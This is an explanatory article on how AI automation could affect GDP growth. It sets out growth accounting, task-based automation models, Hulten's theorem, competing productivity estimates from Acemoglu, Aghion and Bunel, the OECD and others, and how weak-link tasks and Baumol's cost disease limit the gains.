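# How AI automation affects GDP growth and investment in AI

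## What makes GDP grow, and why growth has stayed near 2 percent

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Economic growth is usually measured as the yearly percentage change in GDP after inflation, which tends to be around 2 percent in rich countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise that rate by taking over work that people now do. A faster-growing economy could then spend more on AI, equipment and buildings, which would raise output again. Economists disagree about how strong this feedback loop is, and published estimates range from a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth to growth rates above 30 percent a year.

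### Growth accounting

An economy produces goods and services with labour and capital. Capital is the equipment, buildings, software and computers that people use to make other things. It wears out or becomes obsolete, which economists call depreciation, and investment replaces it and adds to it. The investment share is the fraction of GDP that goes into new capital instead of consumption. The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by one year's GDP. The labour share and the capital share are the fractions of income from production that go to workers and to the owners of capital.

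*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, uses a model with US numbers in which workers receive 60 percent of income and capital owners 40 percent. The capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP, and 5 percent of it depreciates each year. Replacing the worn-out capital costs 17.5 percent of GDP (5 percent of 3.5 years' worth), and making the stock 2 percent bigger costs another 7 percent. This economy must therefore invest 24.5 percent of its GDP for capital to keep up with 2 percent growth.

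Growth accounting splits GDP growth into three parts:

GDP growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + TFP growth

The income shares serve as weights because firms in a competitive market pay for each input roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns 40 percent of income, then 1 percent more capital adds about 0.4 percent to output. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. It includes better technology, but also better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers to more productive firms.

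Korinek and colleagues assume that, without AI, TFP grows by 1 percent a year and the labour force by 0.33 percent. If capital grows by 2 percent, GDP growth in percent is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.33 + 1 ≈ 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does the same calculation every year for private businesses outside farming. According to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), their output grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, capital by 2.7 percent, labour by 1.1 percent and TFP by 0.8 percent. Weighting capital growth by 0.4 and labour growth by 0.6, then adding TFP growth, gives the output figure to within a tenth of a point. More than half of the labour growth came from a more educated and experienced workforce, and the rest from longer total hours. TFP growth is erratic. It was 1.5 percent in 2024, almost twice the 2025 figure, and has averaged 0.9 percent since 1987.

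### Why more capital is not enough

A courier firm with ten drivers and eight vans can put an idle driver on the road by buying a ninth van, and another by buying a tenth. An eleventh is useful only when another van is being repaired, and a fifteenth would add almost nothing. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. When the amount of labour is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the one before. The decline is more gradual for a whole economy. If capital's share of income stays at 0.4, doubling the capital stock raises output by about 32 percent, and raising output another 32 percent takes twice as many new machines as the first increase did.

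The American economist Robert Solow built the standard theory of growth on this property. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, assumed that people save and invest a fixed fraction s of output and that the labour force grows at a rate n. Writing r for capital per worker and F(r, 1) for output per worker (net of depreciation), the model comes down to one equation:

change in r = s × F(r, 1) − n × r

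The left-hand term in the subtraction is the new capital per worker that saving pays for, and the right-hand term is the capital needed to equip new workers. As capital per worker rises, diminishing returns make the first term grow more and more slowly, while the second grows in proportion to capital per worker, so in the usual case the two become equal at some level. Below that level capital grows faster than the labour force, and above it more slowly, so the economy settles there from either side. Unless technology improves, output then grows only as fast as the labour force, and output per worker stops growing.

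A popular earlier theory, developed by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that each unit of output needed a fixed amount of capital. This suggested that a country with spare workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow recalled finding this implausible in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987). In his own model, a country that saves more grows faster for a while and ends up richer, but its lasting growth rate does not change.

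Even a temporary rise in growth takes a lot of investment. Suppose a country with the numbers above wants GDP to grow by 3 percent a year instead of 2, using only more capital. Capital has a weight of 0.4, so it must grow 2.5 percentage points faster. Since the capital stock equals 3.5 years of GDP, that takes extra investment of 8.75 percent of GDP, which raises the investment share from 24.5 to about 33 percent. Growth reaches 3 percent at first. But if investment stays at its new share, growth falls to about 2.6 percent after ten years, 2.4 percent after twenty and 2.1 percent after fifty, because the larger stock needs more replacement and each addition yields less. GDP ends up about 23 percent higher than it would have been, growing at 2 percent again. To hold growth at 3 percent, the country would have to raise its investment share every year, and in roughly 75 years it would be investing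 everything it produced.

### Balanced growth

Steady growth is still possible when technology improves steadily. Capital and GDP then grow at the same rate, and the capital-output ratio stays put; economists call this a balanced growth path. Setting capital growth equal to GDP growth in the accounting formula gives

GDP growth = labour growth + (TFP growth ÷ labour share)

which with the numbers above is 0.33 + 1 ÷ 0.6, or 2 percent. TFP growth of 1 percent thus produces 1.67 points of GDP growth. The additional 0.67 comes from capital: higher productivity raises output, a constant investment share turns part of that output into new capital, and the new capital raises output further. This multiplier matters for AI, since any lasting gain in TFP growth would bring extra capital along with it.

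It also means that the usual accounting credits capital with growth that technology caused. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), a survey by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, corrects for this by counting only changes in the capital-output ratio as capital's contribution. US output per hour in private business grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. By this method, capital contributed 0.1 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.3 and TFP 2.0. Even with the usual method, Solow's original estimate attributed seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour from 1909 to 1949 to technical change.

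I would not read these splits as proof that investment hardly matters, and neither did Solow.

Much new technology enters production only as part of new equipment, so a country that invests little may also adopt new methods slowly. In his lecture, Solow reported mixed evidence for this idea. The growth accountant Edward Denison found that it did not help explain the US data any further, while Edward Wolff compared seven large economies from 1880 to 1979 and found that those investing fastest also had the fastest TFP growth. Solow liked Wolff's interpretation but acknowledged that fast technical progress might instead be driving investment by making it profitable.

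### The record

The United States has stayed close to a balanced growth path. GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, an average of about 2 percent a year. Jones gives 1.76 percent for 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent for 1929 to 2007. Growth also varied within those periods, averaging 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and 1.8 percent over the next two decades. The Great Depression cut GDP per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak. The ratio of capital to output has also been fairly stable, at about 3 on the broadest measure.

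These are figures per person, and total GDP has often grown faster because the workforce was growing. The potential labour force grew by around 2.5 to 3 percent a year in the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth, Accessible Data* (2026). Its growth has generally slowed since, which is why 2 percent is now a reasonable baseline for total GDP as well. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects potential GDP, the most the economy can sustainably produce, to grow by 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036. These projections already include some effect from AI. In its main outlook, CBO expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth while an ageing population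 holds back the supply of labour.

It is less clear why the rate has been so steady. Trammell and Korinek (2023) offer part of an explanation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory. Capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so labour becomes the bottleneck, and the most profitable inventions tend to be those that let each worker do more. If technology lets each worker do about 2 percent more each year, capital and output per person grow at the same pace, and labour's share of income holds steady. The economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out both the steady growth and the steady labour share in 1957.

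That does not explain the pace of invention itself. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and none of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), in discussing Jones's recent work, raises the possibility that the economy needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI might only help sustain that rate. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

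Growth has also accelerated before, though over centuries, so there is less reason to treat 2 percent as fixed. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, GDP per person only doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then grew by 1.2 percent a year to 1900 and 1.9 percent a year over the following century.

### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can make an economy permanently richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose a technology raises output by 10 percent and takes ten years to spread. Growth runs about 1 point higher during those ten years, then returns to 2 percent, and GDP stays 10 percent above its old path. Economists call this a level effect. With a growth effect, growth would stay 1 point higher permanently, and GDP would be 63 percent above the old path after fifty years. The two cases would look the same in GDP figures for the first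 ten years, which is one reason to be careful with short-run evidence about AI.

Small differences in a lasting growth rate add up quickly, and large ones are hard to picture:

| GDP growth per year | Years for GDP to double | GDP after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The 15 percent row is the growth rate that Korinek and colleagues reach for 2030 in the most extreme of their three scenarios.

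### What automation changes

How quickly returns to capital diminish depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital. If firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.5; if they use 10 percent more, it is 1. The courier firm's elasticity is close to zero, since each van needs a driver however much drivers are paid. Capital and labour are complements when the elasticity is below 1, so a shortage of either limits output, and substitutes when it is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. At exactly 1, the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant however much capital accumulates.

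Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. They note that estimates of this second elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, so 0.5 is more an assumption than a measurement.

If the courier firm's vans drove themselves, it could add an eleventh van, or a fiftieth, without hiring anyone, and a shortage of drivers would no longer limit what a new van is worth. Automation lets capital do one task after another that only labour could do before. Income shifts from labour to capital, so capital, the input that an economy can build more of, gets a larger weight in the growth formula. With a capital share of 0.6 instead of 0.4, an extra point of GDP growth would need capital to grow 1.7 points faster,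 not 2.5. In the limit, where output is proportional to capital, diminishing returns vanish and higher investment raises growth permanently. In a 2001 addendum to the lecture, Solow thought that exact proportionality had little evidence or theory behind it, but he was writing about economies that needed workers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series. They describe its main benefit so far as moving tasks from people, who improve at them slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Since the 2 percent growth rate already includes these gains, for AI to raise growth above it, machines would have to take over tasks faster than before, or take over the tasks that have so far limited the gains from the rest.

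## How automating tasks raises output

Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine will do each one. Jones and Tonetti trace this approach to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which firms replace workers with machines one task at a time. In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added the possibility that new tasks for people appear while machines take over old ones. Many estimates of what AI will add to growth over the next decade combine this model with a short formula for adding up the savings on each task. The estimates differ mainly because economists put different numbers into the formula.

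### Who does which task

In the version that Korinek and colleagues use, either labour or capital can do the whole of a task:

amount done = (labour × labour's productivity at the task) + (capital × capital's productivity at the task)

A firm uses either labour or capital for a task, whichever is cheaper. The cost of using labour is the wage divided by how much a worker gets done. The cost of using capital is the rental rate (the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, including depreciation) divided by how much that unit gets done.

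Suppose a lawyer costs a firm $90 an hour and reviews three contracts an hour, or $30 per contract. The firm would switch to an AI system that costs $20 per contract but not to one that costs $40. If lawyers' pay rose above $120 an hour, it would switch to the $40 system too. So automation depends on wages and the price of capital as well as on what machines can do.

If we line up all tasks by how good capital is at them relative to labour, there is a cutoff. Capital does everything on one side of it and labour everything on the other, and the cutoff moves as machines improve. Total output Y then combines all the tasks:

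Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i done, ωᵢ is the task's share of total spending before AI arrives, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5, which means that tasks that improve slowly limit how much total output grows.

If the cost of AI contract review falls gradually, the firm switches when that cost reaches the $30 it already pays per contract, so it saves nothing at first. Jones and Tonetti show that, in general, the switch itself adds no productivity when automation proceeds smoothly. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving. But AI may improve less smoothly. A new model might review contracts for $10 each when no machine could review them the year before, and the firm would then save $20 per contract immediately. Korinek and colleagues assume such jumps.

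### Displacement, new tasks and so-so automation

Suppose the firm switches to an AI system that costs $28 per contract. It saves only $2, but the lawyers lose the whole $30, which economists call displacement. In general, the entire wage bill of an automated task moves to capital, however small the saving. With augmentation, a lawyer who uses AI to review contracts faster may cut the cost by just as much, but a worker still does the job and gets paid for it.

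New tasks can offset the work that people lose to automation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks that suit people enter at one end of the range of tasks, while old tasks that machines perform drop out at the other. Korinek and colleagues summarise this as the ratio of new labour tasks to automated tasks. At a ratio of 0.5, workers together recover half the wages they would otherwise have lost.

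It is less clear that new tasks raise output. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks restore income to workers but add no separate gain to GDP, because they cost as much as the tasks people already do. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, adding one more could even reduce output, since production then depends on one more thing going right. They prefer to think of inventions as new procedures for tasks people have always done. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

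Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces many workers while cutting costs only slightly. A calculation with Korinek and colleagues' model shows how the size of the saving affects wages. If AI takes over tasks that account for a tenth of the economy's wage bill, and no new tasks appear, the same amount of labour has to move to other work whether AI does these tasks 60 percent more cheaply or only 5 percent more cheaply. But with the model's standard values for everything else, the average wage ends up about 3 percent higher than without AI in the first case and almost 5 percent lower in the second. In both cases firms need much more capital to do the automated work, which drives up the price of capital. Only the larger saving is enough to cover this and still raise wages. If capital could expand without becoming more expensive, wages would rise in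 both cases.

### Adding up the savings

Economists use Hulten's theorem, published by Charles Hulten in 1978, to estimate how improvements in single tasks affect the whole economy. For small improvements in an efficient economy, TFP rises by the percentage cost saving in an activity multiplied by spending on that activity as a share of GDP. If contract review costs 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 percent.

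The reason is that the economy can now produce everything it did before with 0.1 percent fewer resources. Firms will also reallocate workers and machines, but these were already earning about as much in one use as in another, so small moves add almost nothing to output. The theorem can therefore be applied without knowing how easily one task can replace another.

For AI, the formula becomes:

TFP gain = labour share × share of tasks affected × share of their instances done with AI × cost saving on each

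An instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract. The third term is there because some firms will use AI for a task and others won't.

Korinek and colleagues work through an example. Workers receive 60 percent of income. AI affects 30 percent of their tasks and performs 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, which makes 12 percent of all the work that people did, or 7.2 percent of GDP. The cost of each instance falls by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. (Log points are close to percentages when changes are small, and they make larger changes easier to add up.) The gain is then

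0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or a little over 3 percent. It makes no difference to this result whether AI automates the work or augments the worker, because only the fall in cost counts.

The formula multiplies four inputs together, so disagreements about them multiply too. If two economists agree on one input but the first uses values twice as high for the other three, the first economist's answer will be eight times as high.

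### Acemoglu's estimate and a reply ten times larger

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known low estimate, which first circulated as a working paper in April 2024. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel accepted the same formula but arrived at a gain about ten times as large. The two sets of inputs are:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
| --- | --- | --- |
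| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI will pay off within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The exposure figure contributes most to the gap. Changing one input at a time raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.07 points a year to 0.21 with the higher exposure figure, 0.15 with the higher share of profitable uses, and 0.10 with the larger saving.

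It is also the hardest change to defend. Acemoglu took his 20 percent from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who used a broader measure of exposure, based on the abilities that jobs require rather than individual tasks. But Aghion and Bunel combine that figure with a 40 percent saving from experiments on writing, coding and customer service, where AI was already known to help. The average saving should probably be smaller across a wider set of tasks.

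Their criticism of Acemoglu's assumption about profitability is stronger. He uses an estimate by Maja Svanberg and colleagues that 23 percent of computer vision tasks were worth automating for US firms at the prices of the time, and holds that share constant for ten years, which leaves out any fall in the cost of AI. Svanberg and colleagues projected that the share would rise within a decade to about 50 percent if costs fell by around 20 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halved every year. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the cost of AI models of a given quality fell by about 80 percent in two years, which is faster than halving annually. But firms also have to pay for data, training and reorganisation, and these costs need not fall at the same rate. Even if 80 percent of tasks were worth automating, Acemoglu's other inputs would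 give only 0.24 percentage points of growth a year.

The estimated labour cost saving depends on which experiments one counts. Acemoglu averaged the results of a study of customer service and one of professional writing. He left out an experiment in which programmers finished a coding task 56 percent faster, because he considered the task too narrow, but Aghion and Bunel included it. Acemoglu also argued that even his estimate of 0.7 percent over ten years might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expected smaller savings on work where the right decision depends heavily on context, and allowing for this reduced his estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

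Aghion and Bunel vary all the inputs within the ranges they found in the literature and estimate that AI adds between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, a range that includes Acemoglu's estimate. They also use a separate method, which assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States around 2000, annual productivity growth rises by 0.8 points, and if it matches electrification in Europe in the 1920s, by 1.3 points. In either case, they expect the boost to growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, leaving productivity at a higher level.

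### Other estimates on the same formula

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects the main forecasts and their assumptions. The table below shows four of them using the terms of the formula. They come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD row uses newer figures from Filippucci and colleagues, most of whom work at the OECD.

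| Estimate | Date | Work affected | Share done with AI | Saving on each task | Extra growth per year, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Up to 25% | Widespread adoption | No single figure | 1.5 (US labour productivity) |
| IMF | April 2025 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.2 (productivity, Europe) |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | 42% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.15 (US GDP) |
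| OECD | March 2026 | 20–60%, by country and scenario | 30–60% of US firms by 2034 | 30% | 0.4–1.2 (US real income per person) |

The last column mixes several measures. Labour productivity usually rises about 1.5 times as much as TFP, so Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points correspond to about 1 point of TFP growth.

The Goldman Sachs figure is now mainly of historical interest. It dates from a few months after ChatGPT was released, and it applies to the ten years after AI comes into widespread use, which may not be the next ten years. It also fits the formula poorly, because part of it rests on firm-level studies in which workers' productivity grew about 2.6 percent a year faster after their employers adopted AI.

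The IMF estimate comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, by Florian Misch and colleagues. They start from Acemoglu's inputs but assume the gains arrive over five years instead of ten, which alone doubles the yearly figure to 0.14 percentage points. They also try broader measures of what AI can do, and their preferred result is a gain of about 1 percent over five years.

Penn Wharton projects a 3.7 percent gain in GDP by 2075. Multiplying 42 percent by 23 percent gives about 10 percent of GDP, and a 40 percent saving on that is 4 percent, which is close to the projection. Less than half of the gain arrives by 2035, because adoption takes time and the savings start out smaller. The yearly figure is therefore low partly because of the period chosen. The effect on growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

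The OECD has revised its estimates of AI's effect on productivity several times. *Miracle or Myth* (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) raised the upper end for labour productivity to 1.3 points in the countries with the most to gain, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) puts the US gain at up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year.

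Two choices make the OECD's results higher than Acemoglu's. First, Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only labour, so he multiplies the saving by the labour share, 0.57. Filippucci and colleagues argue that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk, so they count the whole 30 percent as a TFP gain. Doing the same in Acemoglu's calculation would raise his estimate from 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points a year.

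The gain in output depends heavily on how many firms adopt AI. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of US firms used AI in their core business in 2024, and they project future adoption from the spread of older technologies. Ten years after each technology became easy to use, electricity had reached 23 percent of US firms, computers and the internet about 40 percent, and mobile phones 60 percent of individuals. If half of a country's tasks are exposed to AI, adoption rises from 4 to 40 percent, and using AI raises productivity by 30 percent, their formula gives a total gain of 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.3, or 5.4 percent over ten years. That is about half a point of TFP growth a year, or 0.8 points of income growth once they multiply by 1.5 to account for extra capital.

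This probably overstates the gain for a given level of adoption, because a firm that uses AI in its core business may not use it for every task where it could. But adoption may come faster. It grew by about 50 percent between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union. If it stays on that path, the adoption rate will reach about 60 percent in ten years, as in the OECD's fast scenario.

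The evidence on savings per task is better, but it is getting old. The supplemental appendix to Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2026 paper lists seven experiments and similar studies, with an average gain of 37 percent, or 31 percent without coding. These averages mix time savings with increases in output, although someone who needs 40 percent less time per task can do 67 percent more tasks per hour. Converting everything to output per hour raises the average to 57 percent, or 41 percent without coding, which makes the OECD's 30 percent look cautious. The seven studies took place between 2020 and 2023, so the tools they tested are all at least about three years old. The OECD's exposure ratings also refer to the language models of 2023.

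More recent data point to larger gains. According to *AI Economics* (2026), which compares the two approaches, Anthropic applied the same framework to records of how people use its model Claude and estimated productivity growth of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. These records cover current tools and real work, but people use AI mostly for tasks where they expect it to help, and the savings on those tasks may be larger than on other work AI could do.

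### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers existing tasks that become cheaper, but much of the benefit of earlier technologies came from new products. Penn Wharton's projection excludes new products and improvements in quality, and Filippucci and colleagues note that firms may also find new ways to organise work around AI. Acemoglu warns of harmful new uses, such as manipulative algorithms and addictive content, which could add to GDP without making people better off.

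Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points also leaves out research. It includes only AI's effect on producing goods and services, but they think AI could also permanently raise growth by helping people find new ideas. A 2023 estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek includes both effects. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, which gives a one-time gain of 18 percent spread over ten years. They then added 1 percentage point of growth a year from faster innovation. After twenty years, this extra growth contributes more than the one-time gain, but they assumed its size rather than deriving it from evidence about research.

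The formula also leaves out the extra investment that follows a TFP gain. According to the French bank BNP Paribas, Acemoglu's 0.7 percent gain in TFP becomes a 1.1 percent gain in GDP once such effects are included. Automation can also raise the demand for capital directly, in which case GDP may rise far more than TFP. In the example of so-so automation above, where AI takes over a tenth of the wage bill and saves 5 percent, the formula gives a TFP gain of only 0.3 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP rises by about 8 percent because the capital stock grows by a fifth. Someone has to finance the new capital, but an estimate of TFP alone would leave out nearly all of the rise in GDP.

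Finally, the theorem is exact only for small changes. The formula weights each task by its share of spending before AI. When tasks are complements, a task that becomes much cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, so further savings on it raise output by less and the formula overstates the gain. The difference is small in Korinek and colleagues' worked example, where the formula gives 3.2 percent and the exact gain is 2.9 percent. If the saving on each instance were twice as large, at 0.9 log points, the formula would give 6.5 percent and the exact calculation about 5.3 percent. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, the formula would understate the gain, because spending would shift towards the tasks that AI had made cheap.

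The same thing can happen between industries, as spending moves from those that AI improves towards those it does not. Filippucci and colleagues find that this reduces the US gain only slightly if consumers switch readily between products, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

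## Why the tasks that still need people hold growth back

Adding up the cost savings on each task gives a good estimate of AI's effect on GDP when AI makes a few tasks somewhat cheaper. But if AI made a third of all work nearly free, the effect would depend mainly on the other two thirds. Economists call a task a weak link if it improves slowly and other tasks cannot replace it. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links.

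Computers are the usual example of how tasks that still need people limit growth. A desktop now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, though as Jones points out, a person still decides which one. Economists often trace this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

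### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also tend to take up more of the economy over time. In 1967 the economist William Baumol noted that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while many services with slow productivity growth take up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on personal care, such as nursing and childcare. Productivity grows by 10 percent a year in manufacturing and not at all in care, so GDP grows by about 5 percent a year at first. After 48 years, the price of manufactured goods relative to care has fallen to about a hundredth of its starting level. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, people now spend only 9 percent of their income on manufactured goods, so GDP grows by less than 1 percent a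 year even though manufacturing productivity still grows by 10 percent.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), apply this to automation. In their model, people do some tasks and machines do the rest, and the tasks are complements. Write β for the fraction of tasks that machines do, K for capital and L for labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, income divides as follows:

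capital income ÷ labour income = (β ÷ (1 − β))² ÷ (K ÷ L)

If machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing two thirds, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks doubles from 1 to 2. Its square rises from 1 to 4, so capital's income quadruples relative to labour's. But if capital per worker also quadruples, the price of what machines produce falls enough to return the split of income to where it started. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race between automation, which raises capital's share of income, and falling prices, which lower it.

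In a simulated economy where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, GDP grows at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers still earn the other two thirds or so, even as they concentrate in an ever smaller set of tasks, because those tasks are essential and have become expensive.

This fits the twentieth century better than Zeira's original model, in which the elasticity is 1. In that model, automation keeps raising both growth and capital's share of income, but for most of the century neither kept rising. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo can explain the same facts without weak links. If new tasks for people appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated fraction of tasks stays constant, and so do the growth rate and the income shares. So a steady growth rate doesn't by itself show that tasks are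 complements.

### What perfect automation would add

To see how much weak links matter, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed.

The answer follows from the formula for total output in the previous section. It raises the amount of each task to the power (σ − 1)/σ and adds up the results, and each task's part of the sum equals its share of spending. If σ is below 1, this power is negative, so a task's part of the sum shrinks as more of the task gets done. With an infinite amount, it disappears. If the perfectly automated tasks had a share s of spending, the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value, and converting the sum back into output gives

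new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the right-hand side is just 1 ÷ (1 − s).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software and cognitive work. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so at σ = 0.5 an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by 2 percent. They define cognitive work as anything a remote worker could do on a computer, and assume it earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would raise GDP by 50 percent. The table shows results for other values of σ and adds a third case, in which displaced cognitive workers take up the work that people still do.

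| σ | Perfect software | Perfect cognitive automation | The same, if displaced workers move to other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +30% |
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% | +39% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +48% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +368% |

At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite, because no task would be essential any more.

The result for cognitive work depends heavily on σ, and Jones and Tonetti have changed their preferred value. They used 0.5 in their January 2026 draft and 0.3 in March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a July 2026 blog post, cites a value of 0.2. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the gain from 50 percent to 11 percent. According to Conversable Economist, the version of Jones's essay in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* includes a case where cognitive labour accounts for half of all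 inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure for that share when σ is 0.2.

Assuming infinite productivity makes surprisingly little difference, because an AI system that was very cheap and good would raise GDP almost as much as a perfect one. At σ = 0.5, doubling the amount of cognitive work raises GDP by 20 percent and a tenfold increase raises it by 43 percent, compared with 50 percent for an infinite increase. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold increase brings practically all of the gain.

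What happens to the displaced workers matters much more. "Nothing else changed" means that people who used to do cognitive work now do nothing, while the number of nurses and electricians stays the same. But many of the displaced workers would look for other jobs. If they could do the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, that work would have twice as many workers. At σ = 0.5, the three terms of the sum, originally one third each, would become 0 for cognitive work and one sixth for other human work, and stay at one third for the tasks of existing machines. The total would be one half, so GDP would double.

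The true gain probably falls between the last two columns. An accountant might retrain as a care assistant within months, but becoming an electrician takes years, and some people would stop working.

Workers can move to other tasks more easily within a job than between jobs, but the tasks AI cannot speed up still limit their output. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* describes this limit with Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about parallel computing. If a fraction f of the work cannot be sped up, speeding up the rest can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ f. A radiologist who spends a quarter of the day on tasks AI cannot help with could therefore handle at most four times as many patients. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they are paid more. Jones attributes this to radiologists doing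 more than reading scans. He argues that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise wages, but automating all of them lowers wages.

Each of these gains is a one-time increase in the level of output. A 50 percent gain that arrives over ten years adds about 4.2 percentage points to growth each year, so an economy that would have grown by 2 percent grows by 6.2 percent. If it takes twenty years, growth is 4.1 percent. Once the full gain has arrived, growth falls back to 2 percent unless AI has also sped up technical progress or taken over more tasks. At σ = 0.3, the gain of 19 percent adds only 1.8 points a year over ten years or 0.9 over twenty, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good decade.

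### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to work out how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. Their main equation is

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

Both rates refer to how quickly productivity rises on a given task. Baseline growth is people's own improvement plus everything else that raises TFP, such as better products.

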